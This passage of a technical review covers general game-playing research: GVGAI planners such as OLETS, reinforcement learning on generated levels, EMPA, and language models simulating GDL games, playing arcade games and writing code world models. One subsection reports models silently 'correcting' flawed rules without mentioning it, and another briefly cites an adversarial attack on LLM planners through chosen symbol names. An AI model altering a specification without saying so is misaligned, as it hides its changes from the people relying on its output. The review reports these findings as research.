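| Random moves | 10% | 8% | 16% | 14 |

OLETS, by Adrien Couëtoux, was a relative of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The organisers' own MCTS program stored the state that followed each move it tried. Many VGDL games involve chance, so the same move can lead to several states, and the stored one might be unusual. OLETS stored only sequences of moves and simulated them afresh each time. It did without random play-outs and took the game's current score as the value of the positions it reached. It also replaced the average result of a position $n$ with

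$$r_M(n) = \frac{R_e(n)}{n_s(n)} + \left(1 - \frac{n_e(n)}{n_s(n)}\right)\max_c r_M(c)$$

where $n_s$ is the number of simulations that passed through the position, $n_e$ is the number that ended there, $R_e$ is the total score of those that ended there, and $c$ ranges over the positions one move further on. Suppose ten simulations reach a position and one ends there with a score of 0. Five of the others try a move worth 8 points, and four try a move worth nothing. The plain average is 4, but OLETS values the position at $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$, because a player who gets there can choose the better move. In a 40-millisecond search, there is little time for an average to catch up.

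OLETS won 80% of its training runs and about half of its runs on the hidden games. Some of the difference may come from tuning, since entrants adjusted their programs on the training games. But the win rate of the organisers' textbook MCTS program fell at least as steeply, so the hidden games were probably harder for planners in general. They were not harder for a player moving at random, which won 16% of the test runs. Six of the other 17 programs won fewer. One of them, Tichau, tried to press the same button on every turn and won 11%.

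The top three programs finished in the same order on all three sets. Below them, the order changed a lot. One program came 16th on the training games, 7th on the validation games and 6th on the test games, while another went from 13th to 6th to 17th. Ten games were apparently enough to pick out the strongest entries but not to rank the rest.

The scoring system also affected the ranking. IdealStandard, which concentrated on finding paths to objects and exits, had the fourth-highest number of wins on the test set but came 13th because it did well in only a few games. The organisers preferred points to total wins because points favoured programs that did well in many games, which was closer to what they meant by generality. In Camel Race, one of the validation games, IdealStandard came first and OLETS earned no points, because the reward comes long after the moves that earn it and was beyond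 the reach of OLETS's search.

### Different algorithms for different games

YOLOBOT, the most successful program in later years, won four single-player editions between 2015 and 2018. It began with a search suited to predictable games and switched to MCTS if it found that the game involved chance. Other researchers trained classifiers to choose a player from a portfolio based on the game's features. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that the best of these combinations won more often than any of their members alone. Programs of this kind cover more games, but part of their breadth comes from a programmer who worked out beforehand what kinds of game there would be. Pell had made much the same complaint about chess programs.

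The choice of method made a large difference in individual games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues, 2018) lists earlier results for planners. In Superman, where the player catches villains and takes them to jail, MCTS averaged 6,699 points. A planner that evolved sequences of moves averaged 157, and Iterative Width, a search that discards states containing nothing new, averaged 130. In Frogs, where the player crosses a road and a river, the evolutionary planner and Iterative Width won every time, while MCTS won only sometimes.

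These planning results come from *Matching Games and Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (2016), in which Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues tried to find which features of a game suited which algorithm. They sorted the games into four clusters, but the clusters seemed to reflect how difficult the games were, with programs winning often in some and rarely in others. The clusters are therefore weaker evidence for distinct types of game than the contrast between Frogs and Superman is.

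By 2018, the best programs still rarely won more than about half of their runs on the competition's sets. Variants of MCTS and of the evolutionary planner struggled to exceed a 25% win rate across the more than 100 single-player games then available. Lack of time was only part of the problem, because when one researcher gave MCTS up to 30 times its usual budget, it improved only slightly, mostly by losing less often rather than winning more.

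The rankings also depended on a reliable simulator. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe an experiment on winners from 2014 and 2015 in which the forward model was sometimes wrong or the game sometimes ignored the program's chosen move. The organisers' simple sample programs ranked highest, and YOLOBOT did very badly. Later tests confirmed that the planners' results varied widely between games. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested language models on six of the games for *GVGAI-LLM* and ran OLETS for comparison. OLETS won every run of Aliens, a version of Space Invaders, but none on a set of human-designed levels for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

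### New levels and new games

A planner with a forward model can simulate its moves whether the map or the rules are new, so the difference matters little to it, but it matters for a program that learns by playing. A new level of the dungeon game moves the key, door and monsters, but they behave as before, so the player can apply what it already knows. In a new game, the player may have to find out which objects are dangerous and what counts as winning. A good score on new levels shows that a program has learned more than the layout of one map, but not whether it could learn a second game or how long that would take.

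GVGAI's learning track, which ran in 2017 and 2018, gave programs neither the rules nor a forward model. A program saw the current state, as a description or a picture of the screen, and had to learn what its moves did by making them. In 2017, each program had five minutes to practise on three levels of each game, and the organisers then scored it on two others. The winner used a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates how much each move is worth in each situation. A version of YOLOBOT without the forward model did poorly.

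The 2018 rules allowed unlimited training but used only three games, which the organisers published in advance with two levels each. They kept three more levels of each game hidden, so the competition tested programs on new levels of known games. Only one group, from Frankfurt, entered. The table gives average scores on the hidden levels. The winning program used Sarsa, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning.

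| Program | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (Sarsa) | −0.7 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Runner-up (Q-learning) | −1.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Random moves | −0.1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| OLETS, with a forward model | 31.1 | 0.7 | 8.8 |

The winner did no better than random play, and the runner-up did worse. Two entries from a single group are too few to show what learning methods could do, but the scores of one of the organisers' sample programs hint at what was going wrong. The program used a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of moves with a neural network. On one hidden level of the first game, which was very similar to a level it had practised on, it scored 61.5, well above OLETS's 41.7. On the other two hidden levels it scored −1 and 0.3.

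### Deep learning and generated levels

Torrado and colleagues connected GVGAI to OpenAI Gym, a standard interface for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They tested three deep-learning algorithms on eight games, using only images of the screen and allowing each algorithm one million frames per game. The best learning algorithm outscored the best planning algorithm in two of the eight games. In Seaquest, A2C scored 1,200 points, compared with 638 for the planning algorithm MCTS. None of the learning algorithms ever won Frogs, which gives one point for reaching the goal and nothing along the way, so an algorithm has no reward to learn from until it reaches the goal by chance.

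Torrado and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because the learners had hours of practice and the planners had a simulator. The learners also trained only on the first level of each game, and their scores came from that training, so a program could do well by memorising what to do on one map.

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*. They trained A2C on different collections of levels and tested it on levels it had not seen. For some of the training, they wrote a generator that made a new level for every attempt, from between $10^8$ and $10^{24}$ possible levels depending on difficulty. In their "progressive" version, levels started easy, then became slightly harder after each win and slightly easier after each loss. They trained four networks under each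 condition and tested each network 30 times per test set. The table shows average scores in GVGAI's Zelda game after 60 million training steps.

| Training levels | Human-made level 0 (max. 8) | Human-made level 4 (max. 8) | Hard generated levels (max. 6.87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Level 0 | 6.97 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated, progressive | 2.67 | 0.96 | 4.28 |

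The network trained on level 0 nearly mastered that level but did worse than random play on level 4. Training on generated levels greatly improved play on new generated levels, but not on all new levels. On level 4, training on a practically unlimited supply of generated levels helped less than training on four levels made by people, presumably because those four were more like level 4.

The same problem was more extreme in Frogs, where A2C with progressive training won 57% of hard generated levels and none of the five human-made ones. Results were more encouraging in Solarfox, a game about collecting gems, where networks trained on the hardest generated levels did about as well on human-made ones. Justesen and colleagues concluded that generalisation to human-made levels depended heavily on the design of the generator. Luo and colleagues' larger 2026 experiments on the variety of game worlds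 in training agree with this finding.

### EMPA: learning by inferring the rules

A program without a forward model can also try to build one. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe a player that learned an approximate model under the 2017 rules of the learning track. It beat that year's winner but did far worse than planners that had the real simulator. Another project achieved the kind of transfer between games that the Dagstuhl group had hoped for. Its program learned how objects behaved in some of 30 GVGAI games and applied this knowledge to others, which made the learned models more accurate and improved exploration.

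Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) took the approach much further in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their program, EMPA, tries to work out the VGDL description of the game it is playing. It uses Bayes' rule to score possible descriptions by how well they explain what has happened so far. A game with ten kinds of object has more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible descriptions.

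In the dungeon game, EMPA would at first know only that there were several kinds of object. It would plan routes to touch each kind, because it learns most from seeing objects touch for the first time. If it touched a monster and died, it would favour descriptions in which monsters kill the player, and would then avoid monsters. Once it had learned what the key and the door did, it could plan a winning route in its own simulation and use the same rules on the next level.

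The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, which they built from 17 GVGAI games and ten of their own by changing objects, behaviour and winning conditions. Twenty people played each game. To remove clues such as the shape of a key, every object appeared as a plain coloured block, and the colours varied from person to person. The measure of learning efficiency was

$$\kappa = \frac{c}{L} \cdot \frac{c}{t}$$

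where $c$ is the number of levels the player won, $L$ is the number of levels in the game and $t$ is the number of steps the player took. A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. One who wins only two in the same number of steps scores 0.0008, less than a sixth as much, because unfinished levels lower both fractions.

EMPA was more efficient than people on roughly two-thirds of the games. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human figure on 79 of the 90, though that is a generous definition of matching people. DDQN, a deep-learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. Tsividis and colleagues caution against treating DDQN as a serious rival, because it is still moving at random for about the first 1,000 actions, and people have usually finished by then. Comparing EMPA with altered versions of itself was more informative.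 When the researchers replaced its deliberate exploration with mostly random exploration, it failed badly in games where the player has to do several things in order before seeing any reward.

EMPA showed that a program without a simulator could learn much more about these games in a few minutes of play than the learning track had suggested. But it started with a lot of help. It received a list of the objects, their locations and the events that occurred when they touched, so it did not have to interpret a picture of the screen. It also started with VGDL's vocabulary of movements and collisions, and considered only games that end when the number of some kind of object reaches zero. People bring prior knowledge to a new game too, but they don't start with a list of the parts its author used to build it. By Chollet's definition, which takes account of what is built into a system, EMPA's speed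 is less impressive than the comparison with people suggests.

Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether EMPA would work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely. Tetris would be a hard case because VGDL can barely express it, so EMPA could search all its hypotheses without finding the right one. Language models that write simulators in ordinary program code are not limited to what VGDL can express.

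## Language models on the games of the older competitions

A language model can read a game's rules in GDL or in English without anyone first building a reasoner or search program for it. The games of the Stanford and GVGAI competitions are therefore a convenient test of whether a model trained mostly on text can follow rules written for other kinds of program. One research group asked models to simulate Stanford-style games without trying to win, and another asked models to play arcade games. Both tested models from around 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed.

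### Simulating games written in GDL

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the rules of 35 games as raw GDL code. They chose the games from 86 in public collections, looking for long state descriptions, large changes from move to move, very high or low scores in a trial run, and wide gaps between models. The set is varied but not a random sample, and five of the games are versions of checkers.

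The models had four tasks: to give the next state after a move, to list every legal move, to give the state after a series of moves from the start of the game, and to make up a legal series of moves and give the state it leads to. An exact GDL simulator supplied the right answers. One score was the Jaccard index, which compares the correct set of facts $Y$ with the model's set $Y'$:

$$J = \frac{|Y \cap Y'|}{|Y \cup Y'|}$$

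In the tic-tac-toe move from the Stanford section, White completes the top row and the new state has ten facts. If a model adds the X in the corner but doesn't delete the fact that the corner is blank, its answer has eleven facts, ten of them right, and scores 10/11, or about 0.91. The exact-match score, which counts only perfect answers, is 0.

The Jaccard index can be high even when the predicted state is wrong, because most of a state usually stays the same after a move. A model that copied the old tic-tac-toe state would score 0.67. Copying would score much higher in chess, where a move changes only a few squares. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.97 on the next state in chess but got only 15% of the states exactly right. The table therefore shows exact matches, averaged over the 35 games.

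| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| All legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| State after five given moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Five moves of its own, and the state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

The researchers told the models to output only the answer. Llama 3.3, unlike the other three, is not a reasoning model and could not reason before it answered, which probably explains part of its low scores.

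Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the next state in chess correctly in 85% of tests but the full list of legal moves in only 15%, and the other models never got the list right. Long lists are hard to match exactly. For example, if a position has 30 legal moves and a model handles each correctly 95% of the time, it gets the whole list right only about 21% of the time. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's Jaccard score on this task was 0.78, so about a fifth of the moves in its list and the correct list combined were either missing from its answer or illegal. A player could still use such a list, since it needs only one good move per turn, but a search could not rely on it because a missing move might be the opponent's best reply.

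Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73.4% of five-move sequences correct, not far below the figure of about 80% that independent errors would produce at 95.6% accuracy per move. But its scores fell more slowly as sequences got longer than independent errors would imply. It scored 86.3% after one move from the start of the game, when it also had to work out the starting state, and 70.3% after ten moves. Many of its failures came from misreading particular games, which lowers scores about as much on short sequences as on long ones.

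### Correcting the rules without saying so

In a small version of checkers, one misreading of the rules can make a model fail a whole game. The starting state lists both the white and the black squares, but no `next` rule carries the white squares forward, so they disappear from the state after the first move. Models often kept them. Gemini 2.5 Pro always gave the correct next state when it received a ready-made position in this game. When it had to begin from the starting state, it got none of the sequences of one to seven moves right, apparently because of the white squares. Without this game and another with the same quirk, its average after five moves would have been about 78%.

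In the game Farmers, the author left out two rules that would have preserved a player's goods, so a player who buys or grows one kind loses any other kinds already in hand. The models simulated the game as if those rules were there. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the missing rules when Świechowski and colleagues asked it directly whether the description contained mistakes, but it didn't mention them while simulating the game.

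In general game playing, the written rules define the game, even when the corrected version is probably the one the author wanted. Stanford's organisers often made new games by changing a rule or two in a familiar one, and a model that restored the usual rule would be playing a different game from its opponent. Someone who asked for help with a half-finished design might welcome the correction.

Models also made more ordinary errors. In Battlebrushes, where players can move only up, down, left or right, they proposed diagonal moves, perhaps because the game defines adjacency in separate rules. They also misplaced brackets, which made an answer invalid even if every fact in it was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this repeatedly in Battlebrushes, where it scored 5% after two moves and 90% after ten. Formatting errors explain that pattern better than difficulty with long chains of reasoning. If a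 model instead writes the rules as code for a computer to run, these errors matter less, although a silent correction could still end up in the code.

### The same games with different names

GDL rules usually contain descriptive names, such as `cell` or `capture`. Their meanings don't affect a GDL reasoner, but a language model may rely on them, or may recognise chess and answer using what it learned about the game in training. To test this, Świechowski and colleagues repeated the five-move task with the names replaced in three ways. For example, `cell` became `term12` in one version, `openvessel` in another and `AoinIj6` in the third.

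| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered terms | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Dictionary words reduced performance the most. The difference between dictionary words and random strings was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.3, though only narrowly for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS. A random string has no meaning of its own, so the model can learn what it stands for only from the rules. A word like `openvessel` has associations unrelated to the game, which may interfere with what the model learns from the rules. Numbered terms have a different drawback because terms like `term12` and `term13` are easy to confuse.

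*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports a stronger version of this effect. An optimisation procedure searched for the names that did the most harm, and these names made strong models substantially worse at planning. The models failed even though they could partly identify the original names.

Świechowski and colleagues call the losses in their own test mild and conclude that the models did not need to have seen similar game descriptions in training. This is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose nine-point loss with random strings was not statistically significant, but hard to accept for GPT-OSS, which lost four-fifths of its score.

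Neither result shows how much the models relied on memory. A model's score can drop sharply even if it hasn't memorised the game, because good names also help a reader who has never seen it, and a small drop may only mean that the model recognised the game by its structure. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found direct evidence of this. They gave models 360 newly generated planning problems, written in a formal language, where the task is to find a series of actions that reaches a goal. They then replaced all the names with random strings. The number of problems solved fell from 161 to 142 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 205 to 152 for OpenAI's GPT-5, and from 245 to 231 for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best conventional planner solved 234.

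In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight kinds of problem despite the random names. For instance, it worked out that a puzzle about pushing things around a grid was Sokoban. It never identified the other four kinds, yet the number of those problems it solved fell only from 141 to 134. Memory may have helped with the problems it identified, but it can't account for most of its success on the others.

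### Why simulation is not play

Any working program in the 2005 Stanford competition could do all four simulation tasks without error, because it derived each state by logic. Champions differed from programs that moved at random in how they chose their moves, which Świechowski and colleagues did not test. In the task where models picked their own moves, the researchers told them that the moves could be random as long as they were legal.

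The tasks did not involve the `goal` rules either. The 35 games include a large version of tic-tac-toe and its reversed form, in which completing a line loses the game instead of winning it. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every five-move sequence right in both, but it could have done so without using this difference.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also had perfect scores in Connect Four on all four tasks. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested how well models actually play it, along with tic-tac-toe and Nim, and found that even its strongest group of models made mistakes early in Connect Four. Disguising games, for example by changing the marks in tic-tac-toe and leaving out its name, made little difference to how well the models played, and they often recognised the game from its rules.

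*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) measures both how well an AI agent knows a game's rules and how well it plays. The agent played visual puzzles with and without a card that explained the rules. The card raised the share of rules the agent could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but raised the share of levels it completed only from 50% to 60%. In 16 sessions the agent could state every rule by the end, but in seven of them it left levels unsolved. Each rule describes the effect of one move, while solving a puzzle often depends on how a move limits the choices several steps later.

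### Arcade games as text

In Li and colleagues' GVGAI-LLM benchmark, language models play arcade games from the GVGAI competition. The software translates the VGDL rules into English, prints the map as a grid of characters with a key to the symbols, and lists the available actions. It also lists the positions of objects, such as a diamond at row 2, column 7. The game pauses until the model replies with the number of an action and a one-line reason. On the next turn, the model gets a new map but no record of earlier turns. Unlike the planners in the original contest, the model has the rules but no forward model.

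Translating a game's rules into sentences can change the game. Li and colleagues give the example of the rule `avatar key > killSprite`, which they translate as saying that the key disappears and the player obtains it. In VGDL the effect applies to the object named first, so the rule as printed would destroy the player. Their sample prompt shows a map of diamonds, dirt and enemies, apparently from Boulder Dash, where the player has to collect diamonds, but the advice above the map warns against "enemies (gems)". These may be slips in the paper, or the result of shortening the example. If the models received similar prompts, however, some of their failures were due to errors in the prompts.

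Besides wins and points, the benchmark measures how purposefully a model plays. The meaningful step ratio is the share of actions that change the score or the map, leaving out moves that soon cancel each other. Step efficiency compares the average length of a winning run with the longest run on that level:

$$\text{step efficiency} = 1 - \frac{\text{average steps in a win}}{\text{most steps in any run}}$$

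The overall score is the unweighted average of the meaningful step ratio, the reward, the win rate and a measure that favours short runs. On that last measure, a model that wins in 60 steps on average, where the longest run took 300, scores 0.8. The overall score can be misleading, since OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 0.45 in Brainman, which it never won, and 0.35 in Surround, which it always won. The win rate is easier to interpret.

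GPT-4o-mini, a small model already old by 2025, played all 118 games in the benchmark and won about 10% of its runs. It never won on 477 of the 540 levels. Li and colleagues then chose six games of varying difficulty and tested nine models, with five runs on each of five levels. The table compares four of these models with OLETS, the winner of the 2014 contest, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on the games.

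| Player | Aliens | Escape | Zelda | Sokoban | Human-made Sokoban | Boulder Dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 80% | 44% | 72% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 36% | 8% | 28% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 96% | 76% | 68% | 4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R3.2 | 28% | 60% | 64% | 56% | 24% | 0% |
| OLETS | 100% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0% | 56% |
| PPO | 64% | 12% | 8% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

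Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best simulator in the GDL study, won only 8% of its runs in Zelda. Gemini 3 Flash did far better and matched or beat OLETS in four of the six games. The language models did relatively well in Sokoban, where nothing moves unless the player moves it. None of the nine models won Boulder Dash, where rocks fall, enemies chase the player and a badly chosen tunnel can seal off the exit. The figures are rough because each game had 25 runs, so a model that never won could still have a true win rate of up to about 13%.

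The language models also had far more time than the original contest's limit of 0.04 seconds per move, which would have been too short for any of them to respond. o3-mini typically took 36 seconds per move and Gemini 2.5 Pro took 28.

### Walking into walls

Many of the failures were spatial. Models confused rows with columns or up with down, and treated objects far apart in the same row as neighbours. Some kept walking into a wall to reach a key they saw on the other side, instead of going around. In losing runs, the longest stretch without a change of position averaged 137 steps, against 14 in winning runs. These stretches include standing still, which models often did when they could have acted. Losing runs also tend to be longer, which leaves more room for long stretches.

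When the player picks up the key in Zelda, VGDL replaces the object `nokey` with `withkey`. The prompt contained both the rule and the new symbol, but a Gemini Pro model still sometimes concluded that its character had vanished. o3-mini understood the change. Adding explicit coordinates raised GPT-4o-mini's win rate only from 0% to 8% in Aliens and from 0% to 4% in Escape, and it stayed at zero in the other four games.

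Li and colleagues also tried giving six of the models a record of recent turns. They compared the results level by level, found no significant differences, and concluded that the models' main weakness was spatial reasoning, not memory. But with only five runs per level, even a change from no wins to five could not have been significant in their test. Over all five levels of Aliens, Llama 3.2 90B went from no wins in 25 runs to 13, which would happen by luck only about three times in 100,000 if the runs were independent. It makes sense that the record helped, because a single map doesn't show which way an alien is moving. Some of the failures in Aliens that looked like poor reasoning were therefore probably due to missing information, which is a fault of the harness. In Zelda, however, o3-mini's win rate fell from 72% to 40% with the record.

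### Tests with newer models

No one appears to have repeated either study with the models of late 2026. The nearest equivalent to the GDL study is in *World Agent*, where Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how small rule-governed worlds would develop. They scored only the details that changed, so models earned nothing by copying the old state. With explicit rules and no feedback, average scores fell from 0.68 out of 1 for the earliest predictions to 0.44 for the latest. When the models had only a loose description of the rules, scores fell to 0.04 by the end. When they learned the true state after each step, their accuracy hardly declined. The test used only six worlds and mostly smaller or cheaper models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it provides little evidence of what the strongest models can do.

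For arcade games, the closest test is *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), which also shows games as grids of characters with a key. In Craftax, a long game of survival and exploration across nine floors, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward from the grid, 3.7% from images, and 0.3% from the game's original text description, which lists objects by their coordinates. A poor result in one of these formats would therefore reflect the format as much as the model.

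With more time to reason, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15.8%. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, reached 51.4% with the same harness and reasoning setting. That result comes from a single episode, so the exact figure means little, but a gap this large suggests that the win rates in GVGAI-LLM are a poor guide to how well current models could play those games.

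## Language models that write a simulator of the game and search in it

A language model that makes mistakes when it tracks a game move by move may still be able to write the rules once, as a program. A conventional search algorithm can then choose moves using the program as its forward model. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), where they call the simulator that the language model writes a "code world model".

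### From English rules to working code

The system prepares for a game and plays it in five steps:

1. A player that moves at random plays five sample games. The system records each state, the legal moves, the chosen move and the rewards.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules in English together with these records. It writes Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state, return the rewards and show whose turn it is or that the game is over.
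3. The system turns each recorded step into a test. If a sample game of tic-tac-toe began with an X in the centre, the test applies that move to an empty board and checks that the result is a board with one X and O to move.
4. When the program fails a test, Gemini gets the code and the error message and writes a new version. The system keeps the old versions too, and prefers to repair those that pass many tests or that it has seldom tried. It stops when a version passes every test or when it has called Gemini 500 times.
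5. In the real match, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) runs 1,000 simulations in the program before each move.

For two of the ten games in the study, Gemini also wrote a function that estimates how good an unfinished position is. In the other eight, MCTS used random play-outs.

### Guessing the hidden cards

In a card game, MCTS cannot start from the current state because the player does not know it. Lehrach and colleagues used a variant that starts each simulation from a guess at the full state and pools the results of all guesses that look the same to the player. This requires Gemini to write one more function, which takes everything a player has seen and done so far and returns a complete history, including the deal, that could have led there. The test replays this history in the simulator and checks that the player would have seen and done exactly the same things.

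This test checks only whether a guess is possible, not how likely it is. Leduc poker uses six cards, two each of jacks, queens and kings, and each player starts with one. If a player holds a king, the opponent has a jack with probability 2/5, a queen with probability 2/5 and the other king with probability 1/5. A function that always guessed a jack would pass the test before any other card is visible, but a player who relied on it would bet too confidently.

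Something similar happened in Bargaining, where two players divide a pool of items that each values differently. In the deals listed in Gemini's program, the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, which rules out most valuations. Gemini's guessing function doesn't apply this constraint and draws the opponent's value for each item at random from 0 to 10. The functions for this game still scored 100% on the tests.

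Lehrach and colleagues trained the system in two ways. With an "open deck", the sample games showed everyone's cards. With a "closed deck", they showed only what one player could see, so the system had no true states to compare with its own. It could test only whether the states it guessed reproduced the player's view and whether the program ran without crashing. In real matches, the players never saw hidden cards.

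### Ten games against Gemini

The system played 200 games of each kind against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the same rules and sample games but chose its moves directly. The table gives the system's results with open-deck training. Accuracy is the share of tests on new sample games that its simulators passed. An asterisk marks each of the four games invented for the study.

| Game | Accuracy | System moves first | System moves second | Gemini's forfeits |
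|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5 wins, 95 draws | 100 draws | 0 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 100 wins | 100 wins | 3 |
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 100 wins | 100 wins | 200 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe* | 100% | 89 wins, 10 losses | 93 wins, 7 losses | 0 |
| Generalised chess* | 100% | 100 wins | 100 wins | 189 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | −0.03 per game | +1.55 per game | 0 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 8.9 points to 3.3 | 8.8 points to 4.7 | 1 |
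| Gin rummy | 74.6% | +120.5 per game | +123.0 per game | 199 |
| Quadranto* | 100% | 91 wins, 8 losses | 75 wins, 18 losses | 16 |
| Hand of War* | 98.1% | 35 wins, 56 losses | 33 wins, 62 losses | 16 |

The invented games differ in how new they are. Generalised tic-tac-toe only enlarges the board to six by six and requires four in a row. Generalised chess has a five-by-five board and three kinds of piece with unfamiliar moves. In Quadranto, two players hunt each other on a small grid, and each knows only which quarter the other is in.

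Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their system matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games. But a player that tried an illegal move forfeited the game, and neither side received a list of legal moves. Gemini lost every game of backgammon this way and nearly every game of generalised chess and gin rummy. Under this rule, a player that picks a legal move 90% of the time will get through 20 moves without a forfeit in only 12% of games. The results in these three games show that Gemini could not reliably follow the rules, but they are almost no evidence of how well it would have played if it had. Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence that search gave the system its advantage, because Gemini's moves there were nearly always legal and it still lost.

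In gin rummy, the system's own code was poor too. The scoring phase has many steps, and Gemini had not written a correct simulator after 500 calls. The system forfeited 94% of its games against a search program that had the true rules, and it lost slightly on average to a player that made random legal moves. The system beat Gemini as an opponent because Gemini nearly always made an illegal move first.

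The exception among the ten was Hand of War, in which each player holds three cards from a 16-card deck and the higher of the two cards played wins both. Faulty code explains part of this result. When the system moved second, 39 of its 62 losses were forfeits, and it lost more often than it won even against random play. With closed-deck training, which should have been harder, it won 95 games against Gemini and lost 67. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that Gemini could represent the game more simply when it had no true states to copy. The open-deck result is therefore weak evidence that Gemini has better judgement in this game.

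### Accurate simulators that play badly

The matches against search with the true rules test the simulators, since two players with the same search and the same rules should do about equally well. Results were fairly even in Connect Four, generalised tic-tac-toe and generalised chess. In backgammon, the system won only 15 of 200 games, although its simulators were 99.9% accurate. It may have lost so often because the search visits thousands of positions before each move, so it will often run into an error that affects only one step in 1,500. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two players as similarly good in all these games, which does not fit the backgammon figures.

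In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a rule to generalised chess that decides the winner by material if the game reaches its maximum length. The rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A simulator without the rule passed every test on random sample games. A player using this simulator scored 40.4% over 4,800 games against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% in an even match.

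If a rule comes up in a fraction $r$ of random games, the probability that $N$ sample games all miss it is

$$(1-r)^N$$

A rule that comes up in 2.5% of games has an 88% chance of not appearing in five sample games and an 8% chance of not appearing in 100. More random games help, but a few games by a competent player can help more. In another game that Aguilar Martín designed, a faulty guessing function passed a test on 2,000 random games but failed when he replaced one with a game by a good player. *Mind-Studio* (2026), which applies the approach to Atari games, scores each simulator separately on how well it predicts the next state and how much it helps a planner make progress.

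The rule in the chess example was missing from both the written description and the samples. OpenAI's models correctly coded rules that the description included, but failed to infer omitted rules even from examples chosen to show them. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models translated rules but did not infer them.

Bargaining is a partial counterexample. The "rules" that Lehrach and colleagues supplied for it were general negotiation advice, such as starting with a strong opening offer and being patient, and omitted the pool of items and the ten-turn limit. Gemini still wrote a simulator that was 98.3% accurate, so the rules must have come from elsewhere. Gemini may have inferred them from the sample games, or it may have seen the game's code in training, since the game is in the public OpenSpiel collection.

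### Language models that write the search algorithm

Lehrach and colleagues chose MCTS themselves and used the language model only to describe the game. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues had the language model improve the search as well. They wanted a single search algorithm that would work well in games it had not been developed on.

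The game-playing program has two parts. The game-independent part chooses which moves to explore, updates their values after each simulation, keeps parallel simulations from duplicating each other, and selects the move to play. The game-specific part suggests promising moves and estimates the value of a position and any hidden information. In chess, for example, the game-specific part would contain the value of a queen, and the game-independent part would contain the rule for dividing 1,000 simulations among 30 moves.

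Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly edited programs for both parts, and the system compiled and tested each new version and built further edits on the better ones. The difficulty was in deciding which part deserved credit for a win, because a mediocre search can win with an excellent estimate of positions. Li and colleagues therefore gave each new search the same game knowledge as a fixed reference search, PUCT, the version of MCTS used in AlphaZero. They scored the new search by

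$$\frac{F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{ref}}}{U_{\max} - F_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $F$ is the average payoff with each search and $U_{\max}$ is the highest payoff in the game. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, a search that raises the average from 0.6 to 0.7 scores 0.25, because it has gained a quarter of what was left to gain. One that raises it from 0.2 to 0.3 scores 0.125.

Li and colleagues developed the search on 50 games in five independent runs. Each run tried about 6,400 programs and cost about $5,400 in model fees. They then compared the five resulting algorithms with 15 established searchers that had been tuned on the same 50 games, giving every program 50 milliseconds per move. One test used 19 held-out games, including Amazons, Skat and Hanabi.

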